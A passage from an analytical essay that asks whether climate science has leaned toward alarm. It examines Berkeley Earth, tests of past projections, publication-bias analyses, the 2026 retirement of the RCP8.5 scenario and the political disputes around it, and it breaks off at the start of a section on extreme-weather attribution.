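In July 2012 Muller went further, writing in the *New York Times* that humans were "almost entirely the cause" of the warming. The team had found that it could reproduce its temperature curve using only volcanic eruptions and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Adding changes in the sun made no noticeable difference.

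This is far weaker evidence than the station comparisons. It shows that carbon dioxide could explain the curve, but anything else that had risen in the same pattern would fit just as well. Berkeley Earth itself says the fit is not proof but sets a standard that rival explanations have to meet. The climate scientist William Connolley called the team's statements "absurdly naive". Payne notes that several more sophisticated studies had also found that people caused most of the warming, so Muller may well have been right, but his curve added little to the evidence.

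### Who accepted it

On 6 March 2011 Watts wrote that he was "prepared to accept whatever result they produce, even if it proves my premise wrong". A hostile blog later reprinted this promise as its *Quote of the Day* (2012). On 20 October, the day the team released its first four papers, he called the project "another rush to judgement, peer review be damned". *Spinning and armwaving deniers decide how best to deny BEST* (2011), a post on another hostile blog, set the two statements side by side.

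He was right that no journal had yet accepted the main results. A new journal accepted them in December 2012 for its first issue, and the following year it accepted the urban paper 26 days after receiving it. Berkeley Earth says that an established journal had refused to consider the results until the methods paper was published, and that waiting would almost certainly have kept its work out of the next IPCC report. Fast review at an unknown journal gives little assurance that the work is sound. The team provided a better safeguard by putting its data and programs online, where Watts or anyone else could look for mistakes.

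Watts's conduct makes it hard to believe that peer review was the real obstacle. In July 2012 he released an unreviewed paper of his own, apparently timed to coincide with Muller's announcement. In it he said that badly placed stations and adjustments had doubled the US warming trend. A year earlier he had co-written a paper that found the errors from bad placement cancelled out in the average.

Judith Curry was in a more awkward position because she was a co-author. Curry (2011) supported posting the papers early, but thought Muller had oversold them and that two of the four were not ready, including the station-quality paper, which carried her name. When a British newspaper reported that she had accused Muller of hiding a recent decline in temperatures, she told Borenstein that the team was not hiding any data and that its results "unambiguously" showed warming since 1960. In 2012 she called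 the record the best land temperature data available, but declined to put her name to the paper on causes, whose curve-fitting she found "way over simplistic".

Lindzen told Borenstein that the rise in temperatures since 1950 was a fact and nothing new. He could accept every number in the record without changing his position much, because he disputes how much of the warming people cause and how bad it will get. Berkeley Earth's record covers only past temperatures, so it can't settle that dispute or show whether researchers exaggerate future warming, the damage it will do or what it would cost to prevent. The Koch foundation told the Associated Press that it was proud to support "this strong, transparent research", but noted that the team had not examined the oceans or the cause of the warming.

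Berkeley Earth still updates its temperature record every month, now using about 50,000 stations. It has also become something of an advocate, with stated plans for a communications programme to strengthen the scientific consensus on global warming and a coalition to promote natural gas as a temporary replacement for dirtier fuels, particularly in China. Later donors listed on its *Financial Support* page include a foundation of the American natural gas industry. That is a conflict of interest when Berkeley Earth recommends gas, but it gives the organisation no obvious reason to exaggerate warming in its temperature record.

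## Have climate projections and published results leaned toward alarm?

Most accusations of alarmism are about the future, but climate scientists have been publishing projections of global temperature since 1970, so some of those projections can now be checked against measured temperatures.

### Seventeen old projections

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues checked 17 temperature projections, published between 1970 and 2001, against measurements. They searched for papers from before the early 1990s that gave both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels behind them, and added the projections from the IPCC's first three reports. They left the 2007 IPCC report out of the main count because ten years of measurements were too few to judge it. They compared each projected trend with the measured one, from publication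 to 2017 or to the end of the projection. They counted a projection as a match if the 95% range for the difference between the two trends included zero.

Ten projections matched observed warming, four showed too much and three too little. To separate errors in the physics from wrong guesses about emissions, the team also compared how much warming each model produced per unit of forcing. Forcing is the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. Multiplying the warming per unit of forcing by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, gives the degrees of warming per doubling.

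The most famous overestimate dates from 1988, when James Hansen of NASA published three warming scenarios, which featured in testimony to Congress that year. He thought the middle one, Scenario B, was perhaps the most plausible, but it overshot the warming that followed by about 54%. Roughly half the overshoot came from the gas levels he assumed rather than the model's physics. He expected too much methane and too many halocarbons (a family of industrial gases), so the forcing in Scenario B rose 27% faster than the best estimate of what happened. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so the model warmed about a fifth too much per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

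| Comparison | Matched | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Warming per unit of forcing | 14 | 2 | 1 |

The team used a shortcut instead of rerunning the old models with real emissions. The shortcut assumes that warming is roughly proportional to forcing, and it fails when forcing changes abruptly. Hansen's low-emissions scenario, one of the two results in the bottom row that came out too high, has forcing that stays almost flat after 2000.

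The score of 14 also overstates how good the early models were. Several from the 1970s ignored the delay while the oceans warm up, which made them too sensitive, but left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small. The two errors partly cancelled. Most of the 17 also overestimated future carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million. That error does lean toward alarm, although it concerns emissions and not the climate's response to them.

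Ten of the 17 projections appeared by 1981, before the growth in federal spending that Lindzen blames for alarm, so they do little to test his theory. The four published from 1990 onwards are more relevant, and all four matched observations on both measures. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, assumed that forcing would rise 55% faster than it did, yet its projected warming still fell within the margin of error. These margins are wide, especially for the 2001 report, which could be checked against only 16 years of data. Hausfather and colleagues found no sign that the models had systematically overestimated or underestimated warming. One of them works at the NASA institute that produced Hansen's model, so the team was not fully independent, but they put their data and code online.

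Sea-level projections have a similar record. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a 2025 comparison by Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues. In 1996 the IPCC projected a most likely rise of almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and satellites measured 9. "Spot on" overstates the match, because the errors partly cancelled. The IPCC underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so its estimates of the other contributions must have been about a centimetre too high in total.

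Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* tested later IPCC projections region by region against satellite data for 2007 to 2022, again a short period for such a test. The projections agreed with the measurements, within a 90% confidence interval, over 96% of the ocean's area. They erred in both directions, but tended to overestimate the part of the rise that comes from added water, such as melted ice.

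### The models that ran too hot

The best evidence that projections have overstated warming comes from the generation of climate models finished around 2020. Several of them put climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, above 5 °C, mainly because their clouds reflected less sunlight as the world warmed. Some of these models also simulated more warming over recent decades than was observed.

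The IPCC's 2021 report removed most of the hot models' influence on its temperature projections, which is evidence against a lean toward alarm. Earlier reports had mostly relied on the plain average of the models. The 2021 report used measured warming, ancient climates and studies of individual processes to estimate that climate sensitivity was likely between 2.5 and 4 °C, then adjusted the projections to fit that range and the observed warming.

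Hausfather and several other climate scientists warned in *Nature* in 2022 that researchers studying the effects of warming were still averaging all the models, including those that ran too hot. Any exaggeration this caused came from using a standard set of models without checking it, a mistake that researchers with no interest in alarm could also make.

### "Least drama"

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues proposed that scientists lean away from alarm, erring "on the side of least drama". They argued that scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for an undramatic one.

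Their best example is sea level. In 2001 the IPCC projected an average rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, which left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica. Some scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than the models had projected. None of the IPCC's projections up to then included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release.

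Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists who had worked on the ozone layer. In February 1992 NASA researchers warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was right, but the late winter was warm and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf for ideological reasons, and a NASA spokesman promised no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the interviewers that scientists' best guesses about the climate were often more dire than what the IPCC published.

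The NASA episode fits poorly with Butos and McQuade's view that a scientist who wrongly backs the accepted danger can share the blame with many others, because NASA's scientists were harshly criticized in public for one mistaken warning. But that warning was an overprediction, so the episode is evidence of excessive caution only through its effect on what the scientists did next.

The claim that climate scientists err on the side of least drama is shaky as a general rule. Brysse and colleagues admit that they had few cases and that the IPCC's first report predicted too much warming. That report's sea-level projection was also too high. Brysse and colleagues also counted emissions tracking the highest scenarios as underestimation, an argument that looks weaker now that RCP8.5, the highest scenario of its generation, has been retired. The omission of faster ice flow has a simpler explanation,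 which is that the IPCC had no model of it that it trusted, and said so in the report.

They may still be right about assessments like the IPCC's, where a large group has to agree on every sentence. The highest sea-level projections in individual studies have generally exceeded the IPCC's, though this may be partly because the two define "highest" differently. But a committee can be cautious even when the papers it reviews lean toward alarm, so the papers have to be tested separately.

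### Looking for missing results

Nobody can count the papers left unpublished because of publication bias, but a funnel plot can suggest that some are missing. An analyst plots every published estimate of the same quantity, with its size on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Precise estimates should cluster near the true value at the top, and imprecise ones should scatter widely to both sides below, forming an upside-down funnel. If low results have gone unpublished, the lower left of the funnel is empty.

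The same gap shows up in a regression of estimates on their margins of error. When imprecise results are published only if they are high, estimates get larger as their margins of error grow. The slope of the regression line measures this bias, and the estimate it gives for a margin of error of zero is supposed to be the true value.

Reckova and Irsova (2015), in *Publication Bias in Measuring Anthropogenic Climate Change*, applied this method to 48 estimates of climate sensitivity from 16 studies. The average was 3.27 °C, but the funnel plot had almost no estimates on its left side, where the low ones would be. In their simplest regression, each extra degree of error went with an estimate about 1.8 degrees higher, and an estimate with no error would be 1.7 °C. Across their methods, the corrected value ranged from 1.4 to 2.3 °C, around half the published average. If they are right, the published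 estimates seriously exaggerate climate sensitivity, one of the most important numbers in the field.

Low estimates of climate sensitivity probably aren't being hidden. Sensitivity is 3.7 divided by the extra heat that the planet sheds for each degree it warms. Suppose two studies measure that heat loss equally well, to within 0.3 watts per square metre. One finds a heat loss of 1.85, which gives a sensitivity of 2 °C with a lower bound of 1.7. The other finds 0.925, which gives 4 °C with a lower bound of 3. The second estimate is twice as large, but its downward error is more than three times as large. A funnel plot of many such studies will therefore lean to the right even if every result is published.

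Reckova and Irsova acknowledge that a funnel can be lopsided for other reasons. They tested whether skewed margins of error explained the lopsidedness of theirs and found no significant effect, but with only 42 estimates they could easily have missed one. Their preferred value of 1.6 °C is also well below the range that the IPCC gave in 2021 based on several kinds of evidence.

*Selective Reporting and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2015) collected 809 estimates, from 101 studies, of the damage in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon. Only 267 came with a margin of error, and these averaged $411. Correcting for selective reporting lowered the average to between $0 and $134. The estimates rose with their standard errors at a slope of about 1.7, close to the slope of 2 expected if authors dropped every estimate whose 95% range included zero. The bias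 was stronger in peer-reviewed papers than in unpublished ones, although the peer-reviewed papers gave lower estimates on average.

Some of the gap exists because the widely used models of the economist William Nordhaus are built so that climate change always does harm, which means they cannot produce a negative cost. When Havranek and colleagues removed these models, four of their five tests still pointed to selective reporting. A deeper problem is that the margin of error in these studies reflects the range of assumptions the economist fed into the model, so there is no reason to expect the results to form a funnel. In a drug trial, the margin of error reflects chance, which scatters results in both directions.

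Richard Tol, an economist who has collected such estimates for two decades, makes much the same objection. He used other tests in *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* (Tol, 2024). He writes in the abstract that publication and citation bias "have pushed the social cost of carbon up", but in the body of the paper he finds "little evidence of differential publication bias". Two of the 16 journals he compared published significantly higher estimates, but they did not consistently favour particular assumptions.

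Tol has somewhat better evidence on citations. Five journals tended to publish papers that cited high estimates, and none preferred papers that cited low ones. Elsewhere, authors seemed to avoid citing earlier high estimates, which Tol suspects made their own look new. That bias would come from wanting to be original and could arise without any grant. He also found no significant differences between authors' countries, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that national funders are paying for particular results, though almost half the papers came from the United States.

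*Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (2024) surveyed experts, who thought published estimates of the cost were too low because they leave out some kinds of damage and discount the future too heavily. Adjusting the estimates to match the experts' views gave a mean of $283 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Tol's mean of $207 is per tonne of carbon, or about $56 per tonne of carbon dioxide, so the adjusted mean is about five times as high. An accuser could reply that the experts have the same incentives as the researchers who published the estimates, and the survey can't rule that out. But much of the disagreement is about how much to value people in the future, which a funnel plot can't settle.

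The largest test of experimental results was more favorable to the researchers. In *No evidence of publication bias in climate change science*, Harlos, Edgell and Hollander (2016) gathered 1,154 results from 120 articles on how warming and more acidic water affect marine life. They found no evidence that results showing no effect were missing from the published research.

The title claims too much, however. The experiments were on sea creatures, so the finding doesn't extend to research on temperature records or climate models. Harlos and colleagues also treated every effect as positive, whether it was good or bad for the animal, so they could have detected a shortage of dull results but not a preference for bad news over good.

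The analysis did find exaggeration in how researchers presented their work. Effects were larger in the abstracts than in the main text of the same set of papers, and the gap was widest in the most prestigious journals. In those journals, the average effect was 5.27 in the abstracts and 2.65 in the main text (in units of the normal variation between samples), compared with 2.04 and 1.60 in the other journals. The prestigious journals also published larger effects, generally from smaller samples. The gap between abstract and main text grew after the IPCC's 2007 report, when the subject was most fashionable, and was no longer statistically significant after Climategate.

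This is the most convincing evidence of a lean toward striking results in the climate literature. A reader who sees only the abstracts in famous journals will get an inflated impression. The Cato Institute linked such abstracts to competition for limited resources and urged the new US administration to re-examine the official assessments behind climate regulation, which is a big leap from evidence about how marine biologists write abstracts.

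### When the government wanted less alarm

American governments have turned against climate policy more than once, so there is some evidence on whether findings follow the funder's wishes.

Under President George W. Bush, a White House official who had worked for the oil industry's main lobby edited government climate reports to stress doubt. NASA's inspector general concluded in 2008 that the agency's press office had played down climate research between 2004 and 2006. But this pressure mainly affected summaries and press releases. Hansen, a federal employee throughout, published an article in 2007 complaining that scientists were too reticent about the danger from melting ice sheets.

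Official estimates are easier to change than those in the research literature. The first Trump administration cut the government's social cost of carbon to a few dollars a tonne, largely by counting only damage inside the United States and discounting future damage more steeply. The Biden administration then raised it far above its pre-Trump level, but published research estimates did not fall and rise with the official figure.

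Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five authors, including Judith Curry and Ross McKitrick, to write a review that the Department of Energy released in July 2025. The five concluded that warming would probably do less economic harm than people commonly believe. The Environmental Protection Agency cited a draft of the review when it proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The government got a conclusion it welcomed by choosing authors already known for such views, without having to change anyone's mind.

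The National Academies advise the government on science and depend heavily on federal contracts, so they had a financial reason to keep quiet about the proposal. In September they responded to it with a study they paid for themselves. Their committee found that the 2009 conclusion was accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger.

The administration has also cut research that it calls alarmist. In April 2025 the Commerce Department ended about $4 million of funding for Princeton University, saying that one project promoted "exaggerated and implausible climate threats". The White House's budget request for 2026 proposed closing NOAA's research office. In December 2025 the budget director, Russell Vought, announced plans to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research, calling it one of the country's largest sources of "climate alarmism". Muir Russell's team had used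 the center's archive to check CRU.

American climate scientists now have a financial incentive to find that the danger is small. It is too early to tell whether many will respond to it, because papers appear years after the grants that funded them. The cuts also make the effect of this incentive harder to test. If American papers become milder, the same researchers may have changed their conclusions, or the government may just have stopped funding the researchers it disliked. Comparing American work with European and Asian research on the same questions would help show which happened.

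## Did climate research rely too much on an extreme emissions scenario?

Climate models have mostly produced about the right amount of warming for a given amount of emissions, but researchers have to choose which emissions to assume. For about fifteen years, many studies used a scenario called RCP8.5, or the very similar SSP5-8.5, in which the world eventually burns several times as much coal as it does now. In April 2026, the scientists who design these scenarios called such high emissions implausible and stopped including them. This is the best example critics have of a whole field settling on a frightening assumption.

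### Five times as much coal

An emissions scenario starts as a story about how many people there will be over the coming century, how rich they will get, which fuels will be cheap and what governments will do. Specialists turn the story into numbers with integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy and the energy system together and calculate each year's emissions. Climate modellers put those emissions, or the resulting gas concentrations, into much bigger models of the atmosphere, oceans and land. Other researchers use the projected temperatures and rainfall to estimate the effects on harvests, coasts or health.

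Big climate models need so much computing that modelling centres can run only a handful of scenarios. The centres agree on a shared set through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), an international programme that starts a new round every six to eight years. Researchers who use the models' results are mostly limited to the scenarios that a small committee chose.

RCP8.5 was one of four "representative concentration pathways" available from 2011. The 8.5 is its forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. McSweeney and colleagues explain that it sat at roughly the 90th percentile of the baseline scenarios then available, which assumed no climate policy. In RCP8.5, coal use grows about fivefold and carbon dioxide emissions about threefold by 2100. That looked more plausible in 2011 than it does now, because emissions had grown by 30% and coal use by nearly 50% in the previous decade.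 The IPCC's 2013 report gave a best estimate for this pathway of 4.3 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels by the last two decades of the century.

Modellers have good reasons to run an extreme emissions scenario that probably won't happen. Temperatures in a climate model vary from year to year, as real ones do, which makes a small warming effect from greenhouse gases hard to detect. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, the paper that dropped SSP5-8.5, expect modellers to need relatively many repeated runs to tell one low-emissions scenario from another. Modellers can detect a very strong warming effect with far fewer runs. An extreme scenario also helps researchers look for tipping points, or for the level of warming at which known ways of adapting stop working.

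### How the worst case became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways without climate policy, so anyone comparing action with inaction naturally used it to represent inaction. Many other no-policy scenarios existed outside the four, some with emissions as low as those in RCP4.5, the second-lowest pathway. *On the death of RCP8.5*, a May 2026 blog post by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, partly blames a breakdown in communication between the energy modellers who made the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

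The phrase "business as usual" made the problem worse because it has two meanings. It can mean a world with no climate policy, or what will happen if people carry on as they are. In 2021 Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote that the label "remains 100% accurate" for RCP8.5. *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (Pielke, 2026) opens with their words. Field and McNutt were right in the first sense. But by 2021 many countries had climate policies, so a world with none was no longer usual, and most readers would take the phrase in the second sense anyway.

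Critics had been objecting for years by then. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi asked whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5, in which people turn coal into motor fuel once oil runs short, and called a fivefold rise in coal use "exceptionally unlikely". Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has become the scenario's most persistent critic, later wrote with Ritchie about what they called the misuse and abuse of climate scenarios. Researchers inside the field objected too. In *Nature* in 2020, Zeke Hausfather, who led the check of 17 old temperature projections, and Glen Peters told their colleagues to "stop using the worst-case scenario for climate warming as the most likely outcome".

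Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 the same year. They argued that warming depends on the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, and that the total so far still matched RCP8.5, which made the scenario suitable for planning up to mid-century. They were right to look at totals, but a running total can stay close to a scenario for years after annual emissions have flattened, as they did in the 2010s. Most of RCP8.5's extra coal use also comes late in the century, so a match in the first fifteen years is little evidence for the part that Ritchie and Dowlatabadi found unbelievable.

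Researchers kept using the extreme scenario despite the warnings. Pielke (2026), in *Media Coverage (or not) of RCP8.5 RIP*, counted more than 2,600 studies that used the high-end scenarios in the first months of 2026, after tens of thousands in earlier years. The count includes papers that used the scenario properly, as a worst case alongside milder ones, so it doesn't measure how often researchers misused it.

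The misuse of RCP8.5 matters most in studies that predict when damage will occur. An estimate of what 4 °C of warming would do to a crop doesn't depend on RCP8.5 being realistic, but a prediction based on RCP8.5 that the crop will suffer this damage by 2100 unless governments act probably overstates the danger. Studies that treated the difference between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 as the benefit of climate policy have a similar problem, because actual emissions have been closer to RCP4.5 for the past decade.

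### The new scenarios

Van Vuuren and colleagues write that emissions as high as SSP5-8.5's "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the introduction of climate policy, and recent emissions trends. They count a scenario as plausible if its likelihood is more than negligible, which they admit is a subjective judgement, and they assign no probabilities to the seven scenarios that replace the old set.

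The new top scenario, High, assumes that governments roll back climate policy and that the price of clean technology falls more slowly. Its designers asked for emissions "as high as plausible" but, evidently having learned from RCP8.5, state that it is "not a 'business-as-usual' scenario". The Medium scenario keeps policies as they stood in 2025 and ignores pledges not backed by law.

Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, analysed the final data when the designers released them on 1 September. He ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model, so the differences in warming come from the emissions and not from any change in the physics:

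| Scenario | CO2 in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | Total CO2, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5, the old highest | about 126 | about 7,600 | 4.7 °C |
| High, the new highest | 55 | 3,820 | 3.3 °C |
| Medium, policies as of 2025 | 34 | 2,814 | 2.9 °C |

The highest total has halved. Even SSP3-7.0, the second-highest of the old scenarios, produced 3.7 °C of warming, more than the new High scenario. These are central estimates, and the climate could respond more strongly. The 5–95% range is 2.6 to 4.4 °C for High and 2.2 to 3.9 °C for Medium.

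Plausibility is a rather loose standard. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, compared the April version of High with the final one and found that total fossil fuel emissions had dropped by about a fifth, from 4,349 to 3,438 billion tonnes. The April figures were placeholders, but both versions followed the same brief. In High, the world also burns considerably more fossil fuel than its known reserves, as Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge, though less than estimates that include undiscovered or currently uneconomic deposits. A critic could therefore repeat a version of Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's objection.

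Medium may be a little high as well. Pielke notes that it lies above other projections of current policies, including a 2026 projection of 2.6 °C from the research group Climate Action Tracker. His further claim that the range from current policies to national pledges now falls below the old 4.5 scenarios is overstated, because by his own figures that range runs from about 4.1 to 5.7 watts per square metre, mostly above 4.5.

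### Did the world change, or was it never plausible?

Officials and several of the scientists involved treated the change as good news. The European Commission's *5 things you should know about climate scenarios* (2026) attributes it to policy and cleaner technology, and denies that it is "a sign of mistakes in the science". Chris Smith, one of the new scenarios' designers, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future". Pielke and others reply that RCP8.5 was never going to happen, so nobody can take credit for avoiding it.

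Hausfather, Peters and Forster tried to measure how much of the change came from real progress. Nobody can observe where the world would have gone without the progress of the past decade, so they substituted the average of all the baseline scenarios in the IPCC's database, which comes to about 3.5 °C of warming by 2100. The April version of Medium gave 2.8 °C, so progress accounts for about 0.7 °C of the roughly 1.7 °C gap between RCP8.5 and Medium. The other 1 °C, well over half the gap, comes from having started with a scenario near the top of the range.

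The three authors' average depends on the same community of modellers who produced RCP8.5, so it is reassuring that outside estimates agree with it. Before the 2015 Paris Agreement, the International Energy Agency expected about 3.5 °C of warming and Climate Action Tracker 3.6 °C. Climate Action Tracker's figure has since fallen by 1 °C, somewhat more than their estimate of progress. They point out that many scenarios in the database are recent enough to include some of the fall in clean-energy costs, so the true starting point in 2011 was probably a bit higher and the progress a bit greater.

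Both sides are therefore partly right, but they are arguing about different things, because a scenario can be plausible without being likely. Detlef van Vuuren, who helped lead the design of both the old and new scenario sets, says that RCP8.5 was always a low-probability case. In *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* (2026), published by FactCheck.org, he compares choosing scenarios to guessing when a driver will arrive. A traffic jam is worth considering at the start of the journey, and the range of possible arrival times narrows as the driver gets closer.

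But the top of the range didn't come down before 2026, as it should have if the range narrows by itself. Hausfather ran the highest scenario of each generation through the same model and got 4.6 °C for the one from 2000, 4.9 °C for RCP8.5, and 4.6 °C again for SSP5-8.5. RCP8.5's designers have a decent excuse, since emissions kept pace with it until about 2015, but the excuse is weaker for SSP5-8.5's designers, who finished their work between 2015 and 2017, as coal use was levelling off. The European Commission is right that no one found a mistake in the climate physics, but scientists did make a mistake in treating a 90th-percentile scenario as the expected future.

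### The argument over 2150

Pielke welcomed the new scenarios but predicted that the climate community would come under "enormous political pressures" to get large changes from something other than carbon dioxide, for instance by raising estimates of climate sensitivity. He accepted that such revisions might be scientifically justified. His prediction is therefore hard to use as a test, because a higher estimate could result from political pressure or from evidence that the climate really is more sensitive. Van Vuuren told FactCheck.org that temperatures had recently risen much faster than in his group's scenarios, and that some researchers take this as a sign of higher sensitivity.

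Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells wrote in the *New York Times* that current policies gave about a 25% chance of exceeding 4 °C by 2150. In a companion post, Hausfather put the chance at about 70% under High, with a 30% chance of passing 5 °C. In September, Pielke (2026) made a more specific accusation in *Fool Us Once*, calling this a "Trojan Horse" for RCP8.5. The integrated assessment models stop at 2100, and the designers used simple rules to extend the scenarios further so that researchers could study slow processes such as the melting of ice sheets. Total carbon dioxide emissions by 2150 under the extended High are about the same as those by 2100 under RCP8.5, so the warming is similar.

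Pielke is right about the extensions. Odds for 2150 "under current policies" assume that nobody changes policy for 125 years, and they aren't based on an energy model. Wallace-Wells and Hausfather also called the results "forecasts", a mistake Hausfather had spent years correcting in others. But they gave the dates, and 4 °C in 2150 is a much milder claim than 4 °C in 2100. Pielke mistakenly says they give 3 °C of warming a 75% likelihood this century, whereas the passage he quotes puts the odds at about even by 2100 and 75% by 2150. Warming under the High scenario can also exceed 4 °C by 2100, without any extension, if climate sensitivity is at the high end of the range.

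### The president's version

By 2025 the criticism had become government policy in the United States. Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a second Trump term, had called for the Environmental Protection Agency to stop using "unrealistic climate scenarios", naming RCP8.5. In May 2025 Trump signed an executive order titled "Restoring gold-standard science", which listed federal agencies' use of the scenario as an example of misleading science. The order said that RCP8.5 rested on more coal than the world could recover, and that scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome. Both statements fairly summarize what Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, and later Hausfather and Peters, had written. The administration had been less careful in 2018, when its officials dismissed the National Climate Assessment as based on the most extreme scenario, although the assessment had used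 several.

Trump's post of 16 May 2026, which accused Democrats of funding "bogus research programs", was less precise than the order. It said that the "United Nations TOP Climate Committee" had "just admitted that its own projections (RCP8.5) were WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney and colleagues took the committee to be the IPCC, and pointed out that the IPCC neither makes scenarios nor decides when to retire them. The IPCC had not said that any scenario was wrong, and RCP8.5 was never a prediction.

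On 23 November Trump raised the subject again, complaining that activists had always described their "Extreme Climate Science assumptions" as settled, according to Raw Story's *'GONE! GONE! GONE!' Trump posts baffling climate rant saying science was 'withdrawn'* (2026). *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'* (Yandell, 2026) reports that he also said a UN climate group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier climate science. No UN group had done so, and Yandell thinks Trump was probably distorting the same change of scenarios.

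Trump's own policies resemble the story behind the High scenario, in which governments abandon climate action and promote fossil fuels. He mentioned RCP8.5 and research money in the same post but offered nothing to connect them.

### Money or habit?

Jessica Weinkle, who teaches coastal policy at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, did try to connect them. In *Statement of Dr. Jessica Weinkle* (2023), she told the US Senate's budget committee that "a dynamic system of conflicts of interest" between climate scientists and the financial industry kept implausible scenarios in use. She listed the Federal Reserve, the White House budget office, central banks and companies that model catastrophes among the users of scenarios she considered implausible or barely plausible. Academics consult for the climate-analytics industry, which sells estimates of climate risk and presumably sells more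 of them when the risk looks large. She also suspected a loop, similar to Lindzen's triangle but with financiers in place of politicians, in which research useful to financiers generates dramatic news coverage, which creates investment opportunities.

Weinkle's best example is the consulting firm McKinsey, which defended its use of RCP8.5 in reports on financial risk by citing a peer-reviewed paper. She says McKinsey's own consultants wrote the paper without declaring the connection. She doesn't name it, but her footnotes suggest that it was the one by Schwalm and colleagues. If she is right, its authors should have disclosed the tie. The tie doesn't affect whether the argument about running totals is correct, which anyone can check against the emissions record.

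The rest of her evidence is weaker. She found that papers in three leading journals increasingly mention banks, insurance and assets. This shows that climate researchers have become interested in finance, but not that finance has changed their conclusions. She did not show that researchers with financial ties chose RCP8.5 more often than others. She also described RCP4.5 and its successor as the upper limit of what is plausible, yet the new Medium scenario, which assumes that current policies continue, has roughly the same emissions as that successor.

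Pielke estimates in *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee* that about two hundred people worldwide make the scenarios, concentrated in two European institutes, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. ClimateWorks and Bloomberg Philanthropies, which campaign for cuts in emissions, have given both institutes money to build scenarios that central banks use to test commercial banks. Pielke says explicitly that he alleges no wrongdoing, but he complains that he could find no published rules on membership or conflicts of interest for a group whose work influences trillions of dollars of investment. That complaint is reasonable given that influence. He is wrong, however, to say that the public had no chance to comment, because Van Vuuren and colleagues describe an open review in 2024 and another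 at the journal.

The dates don't fit a financial explanation. Researchers selected the four pathways in 2007, a year before ClimateWorks existed. Philanthropic money might have helped keep RCP8.5 in use later, but many of the people with these ties also retired it, which counts against the idea that funders paid them to keep it. By Pielke's count, 21 of the 64 people behind the new scenarios had co-authored at least one of the papers that introduced the earlier sets, and two of the three leaders had worked on every generation.

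Practical causes explain more of the scenario's continued use. One stated goal of the 2017 set was to let modellers compare new results with old ones, which is a reason to keep a scenario that reaches 8.5 watts per square metre even if no one thinks it likely. The 2026 designers deliberately dropped that goal. Developing and applying scenarios is also slow. Work on the last set began in 2015, the final climate model runs arrived in 2020, and studies of the effects could start only after that. By the time Hausfather and Peters published their warning, modelling centres had already spent years of computing on SSP5-8.5, and the results were in the archive for anyone to use.

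The same process also kept a scenario that was too optimistic. SSP1-1.9, the lowest-emissions scenario in the old set, had emissions falling rapidly from 2020, which didn't happen, and critics questioned its plausibility too. If researchers had chosen their assumptions purely for alarm, they would have had little reason to keep it.

Delay and convenience can't excuse everyone. By 2022, a researcher who called RCP8.5 business as usual could have found milder scenarios in the same archive, and *Nature* had published a warning against the label. The extreme path gives clearer results and bigger numbers, and the most prestigious journals tend to print bigger effects, as Harlos and colleagues found in marine biology. That creates a career incentive to exaggerate, of the kind Curry describes, which would apply whoever paid for the work.

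## Were the links to extreme weather and economic damage overstated?

Estimating how climate change affected one storm, or how it will affect the world economy, takes many more steps than estimating global temperature, and researchers have to make choices at each step. Critics argue that researchers usually make these choices in ways that produce more alarming results.

### Two chances and their ratio

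An attribution study estimates how much climate change altered the likelihood or strength of a weather event. According to World Weather Attribution's *Methods*, researchers use weather records to estimate how often such an event can be expected now. They then use climate models to compare today's world with a world without the warming caused by burning fossil fuels.

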